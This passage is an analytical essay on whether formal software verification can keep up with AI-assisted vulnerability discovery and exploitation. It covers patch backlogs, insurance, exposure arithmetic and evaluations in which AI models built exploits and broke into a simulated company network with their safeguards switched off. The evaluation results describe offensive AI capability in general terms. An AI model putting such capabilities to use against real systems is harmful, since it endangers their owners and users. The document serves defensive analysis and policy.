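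The contract would need to specify the guarantee. The buyer could ask for a plain-language statement of the property proved, a list of assumptions, files that let an outside expert rerun the proof, and a commitment to repair the proof after updates. The US government gave up some of its influence as a customer when it dropped the stricter rules for suppliers. But when EU countries buy products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, they must consider whether those products meet its requirements.

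Insurers could offer lower premiums for verified software. They now typically ask customers about login security, backups and patching, and have little evidence of how much a proof reduces claims. Many policies exclude some attacks by foreign states.

Widely shared code can expose an insurer to claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than about $130 million. But if all the customers use one library, and a single exploit would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. A proof about the shared library reduces this risk.

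Insurance could also make liability an effective incentive for small manufacturers. The controller company had little to fear from a $200 million lawsuit because it had only $10 million in assets. If the law required it to carry full insurance, a fair premium would be about $20 million without the proof and close to zero with it. Even a small company would then save money by paying $5 million for the proof.

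## Whether proof can keep pace with AI-driven attack

Liability rules and insurance could persuade more companies to pay for proof, but such incentives take years to change what people buy. AI systems have taken only months to become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Whether formal verification can help in time depends on how fast attackers and defenders work, including at the steps that AI does little to speed up.

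### The backlog of reported flaws

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports those it finds to the maintainers. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* with Anthropic's running count (2026).

| | By May 22, 2026 | By November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
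| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If new reports stopped and patching continued at the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

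Some of these flaws matter less than the totals suggest. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. The outside firms probably reviewed the most promising candidates first, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable. Mythos Preview also tends to exaggerate severity. Among 27 flaws that had official identifiers by May, it rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating after review.

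The patch count overstates how well users are protected, because many have yet to install the fixes. Anthropic has also confirmed flaws that it has not reported because it has too few people to process them. According to CyberScoop, the company identifies the human work of checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also struggled to fix AI-discovered flaws fast enough.

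In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles 2026), a testing researcher who filed more than 500 bug reports in a month asks whether bugs that billions of users never encounter are worth reporting. Many may not be if the only concern is accidental failure, but an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users never produce, such as a video frame with 65,536 slices.

Anthropic's list of public vulnerability records also shows the kinds of flaws that proof would have to rule out. About 70% of the 95 records describe memory errors, including one in Firecracker, the virtual-machine software that Amazon wrote in Rust. The rest include missing permission checks and a flaw that let the cryptographic library wolfSSL decrypt messages without checking that they were authentic.

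### From a flaw to a break-in

An attacker still has to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic gave its models five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. The trials were easier than a real attack because they started from known crashes and left out Firefox's sandbox. Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic turned a known Linux kernel flaw into full control of a machine in less than a day, for under $2,000.

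Later attacks carried out more of the steps needed to compromise a victim's computer. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built. Two attack Chrome and Safari after the victim clicks once, and another takes over a Linux machine without any click.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into a whole company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended one. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

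| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the safeguards in the models' public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A company that monitors its network might have caught the models during those 15 hours.

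Models still fail at the hardest tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks have lagged behind these tests. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

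Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and it thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which an AI agent can now find in minutes.

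Formal verification would do little about a forgotten key, so these attacks are weak evidence that it is urgently needed. But they show that attackers adopt AI once it is cheap. If attackers get models as capable as those in AISI's tests, they will be able to look for new flaws instead of relying on old mistakes.

### Flaws that no crash reveals

Memory errors are easier to detect automatically than logic errors because every program should avoid them, while logic errors break rules that apply only to one program. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". When an older version of the library searched "zabb", it returned "b" instead of the whole text. It did not crash, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed the mistake.

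To detect such an error, a tester needs an oracle, an independent way of knowing the right answer. For example, a developer can write a second, slower version of an algorithm and compare the results.

Language models can sometimes work out a program's rules by reading its code. Anthropic tested this on 21 old logic errors in four software projects. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and had to submit an input that made it behave differently from the corrected version. In some trials, the researchers also told the model what rule the code broke. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports the results:

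| Method | Errors found from the code alone | Errors found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model suspected |

In an informal correctness proof, the model argues that the code obeys its rule, but no proof assistant checks the argument. Telling the model the rule raised this method's score from 8 to 21. A precise specification can therefore expose flaws even if nobody completes a formal proof. It would also help an attacker find them, so developers who publish a specification should check their own code against it first.

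Newer models found more of the 21 errors by code review alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The sample is small, and the models' training data may have described some of these errors. But Anthropic also found previously unknown logic errors in macOS, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel.

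In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026), a conference speaker says that the spread of languages like Rust has already begun to shift researchers' attention to logic errors.

### A simple model of exposure

After defenders find a flaw, they have to check and report it, write and release a fix, and get owners to install it. If the software is verified, they also have to prove that the fixed version still meets its specification. Meanwhile, an attacker has to find the same flaw and build an exploit.

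Let N be the number of flaws, D the average number of days from discovery until a typical machine has the fix, and A the number of days an attacker needs. If both sides start on the same day, each machine's exposure in flaw-days is

E = N × (D − A),

or zero if the attacker takes longer than the defenders. The inputs below are illustrative, for 100 flaws in each kind of software.

| Days needed | Browser | Library built into other products | Plant controller |
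|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report the flaw | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Write the fix | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Prove it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Release it | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Install it | 8 | 150 | 750 |
| **Total (D)** | **30** | **300** | **900** |
| Exposure if the attacker needs 100 days | 0 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Exposure if the attacker needs 20 days | 1,000 | 28,000 | 88,000 |

Installation takes half of total time for the library and over 80% for the controller. Faster attacks make the largest relative difference to the browser, whose users were safe when attackers needed 100 days. Proof is the browser's slowest stage. If its developers released fixes before repairing the proofs, D would fall to 20 days and exposure would fall to zero.

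The library's developers have several ways to reduce its exposure of 28,000 flaw-days:

| Change | New exposure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes and proves every fix instantly | 25,000 | 11% |
| Owners install fixes in half the time | 20,500 | 27% |
| A memory-safe or verified version excludes 70 of the 100 flaws | 8,400 | 70% |

Proof therefore helps much more if developers use it to prevent flaws than if they use it only to check patches. The 70% in the last row matches the share of memory errors in Anthropic's public records. The new version would protect owners only after they installed it, but they would then need far fewer urgent patches.

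The model leaves out three things. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixes, so the days between the patch's release and its installation are especially dangerous. An attacker may also have started before the defender, which would add to the exposure. Finally, some machines are never updated and stay exposed to every flaw, which an average does not show.

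### Advantages of attackers and defenders

Defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has n flaws, defenders fix 95% of them in time, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each of the others. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one usable flaw with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.3)<sup>n</sup>.

With 100 flaws, this is 78%. If a proof or a safe language excludes 70 of them beforehand, it falls to 36%.

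But many attacks need more than one flaw. A browser attacker usually has to take over the process that displays the page and then escape its sandbox, so defenders can stop the attack by securing either layer.

Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before they release it, and AI companies can give them access to new models first. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganized its access programs for defenders into three tiers in October. This head start is limited because attackers can download open-weight models, which anyone can run. AISI found that these models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. With a six-month head start, the developers of the library in the example would release a fix after 150 days, but most owners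 would have only about 30 days to install it before the head start ended.

Keeping source code secret may not add much protection. One of Anthropic's five attack chains remotely disables Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can also automate their work more freely than defenders. An exploit either works or fails, so an AI agent has a clear signal of success, and attackers lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders often have no such signal, and a bad patch can shut down the system they are trying to protect. Martin reports that Chismon therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least for now.

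Formal verification gives defenders a similarly clear signal, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempted proof. An AI agent can try thousands of proofs without putting a working system at risk. But the checker can't determine whether an update will disrupt a hospital's other software, so people still have to judge that.

### The argument that only proof can win

Galois argues that defenders will lose a race to find and patch flaws. It notes that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and asks what happens if the next month brings 450 more. Anthropic's growing backlog supports the claim that most maintainers can't keep up.

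Proof may not keep pace with AI-driven attack. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover parts of 123 libraries, but Anthropic has reported vulnerabilities in 680 projects. The proofs mainly rule out crashes and memory errors, so they would miss many of the 30% of flaws in Anthropic's records that are of other kinds. They also don't help anyone who runs a different version of a library from the one that was verified.

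AI is making both attack and proof faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February estimate by AISI that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. There is no comparable measure for proofs about software, but the same general-purpose models do both, so a better model should speed up proof as well as attack. It should speed up installation less.

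If Galois's prediction is right, researchers should find far fewer memory errors in the verified libraries than in similar unverified ones over the next few years. The prediction would be less credible if attackers kept finding exploitable errors of the kinds the proofs cover, or if maintainers declined to adopt the verified versions.

### The argument that bug-finding favors defenders

Others expect AI bug-finding to favor defenders even without formal verification, and cite the history of fuzzing. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders could run them continuously, as OSS-Fuzz does, and fix the flaws before release.

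Fuzzing has made many flaws harder to find, but Claude still found hundreds of bugs in OSS-Fuzz libraries that years of fuzzing had missed. A search with one AI model can likewise leave many flaws for the next model to find. According to the news site The Decoder, Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. Fixing that many also shows that defenders can remove flaws quickly.

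Developers can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b, and c appear in both, then the total is roughly

ab / c.

Suppose one model finds 200 flaws and a second finds 250, and 100 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 500. Together the models found 350 different flaws, so about 150 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because different models tend to find the same easy flaws.

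If Firefox is becoming safer, new models should find fewer serious flaws in the older parts of its code, and separate searches should increasingly find the same flaws. Finding another few hundred old vulnerabilities in the next search would be evidence that Firefox is not becoming safer.

Firefox is also a favorable case. Mozilla has engineers who can fix hundreds of bugs in a month, and browsers update themselves. The optimistic view is much less convincing for a volunteer's library or a plant controller, which are exposed mostly in the months or years after a bug is discovered. Even Chrome, which has similar advantages, was vulnerable to one of the attack chains that Anthropic built. However, Anthropic was trying to help defenders when it found that attack, as the optimists would hope.

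### Specification, adoption and installation as the limits

Another example from Tolmach and Klaus shows why they consider specification and modeling the bottleneck. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a database for coordinating servers, uses a published protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

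The logic-error experiment supports their view, since Mythos 5 found all 21 errors only when told what the code was supposed to do. But Mythos 5.2 found 15 by reading the code alone, so models may soon propose many of the rules. People would still have to check those rules, because a model that infers a program's purpose from faulty code can mistake the fault for the intended behavior.

Adoption and installation may be more lasting limits. Maintainers had patched only 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported by November, and some of those patches had probably not reached many users. In a survey of more than 80 US security leaders by the company Echo, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing their software suppliers was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection, Help Net Security reports.

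For most software outside browsers and large cloud services, the figures fit this view better than the other two. Faster proof doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs the verified software. The view would look wrong if the backlog of reported flaws shrank while AI models kept finding more, or if owners began installing fixes within days.

Removing code is another way to reduce exposure. In *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026), the security researcher Halvar Flake calls attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". A system's attack surface is the parts of it that an attacker can reach. If half of the library's 100 flaws are in features that an owner never uses, she can halve her exposure by switching those features off, without a patch, a specification or a proof.

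After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC similarly urged organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An owner can often disconnect a service the same day, whereas a verified replacement may take years. Disconnecting services also leaves less code to verify.
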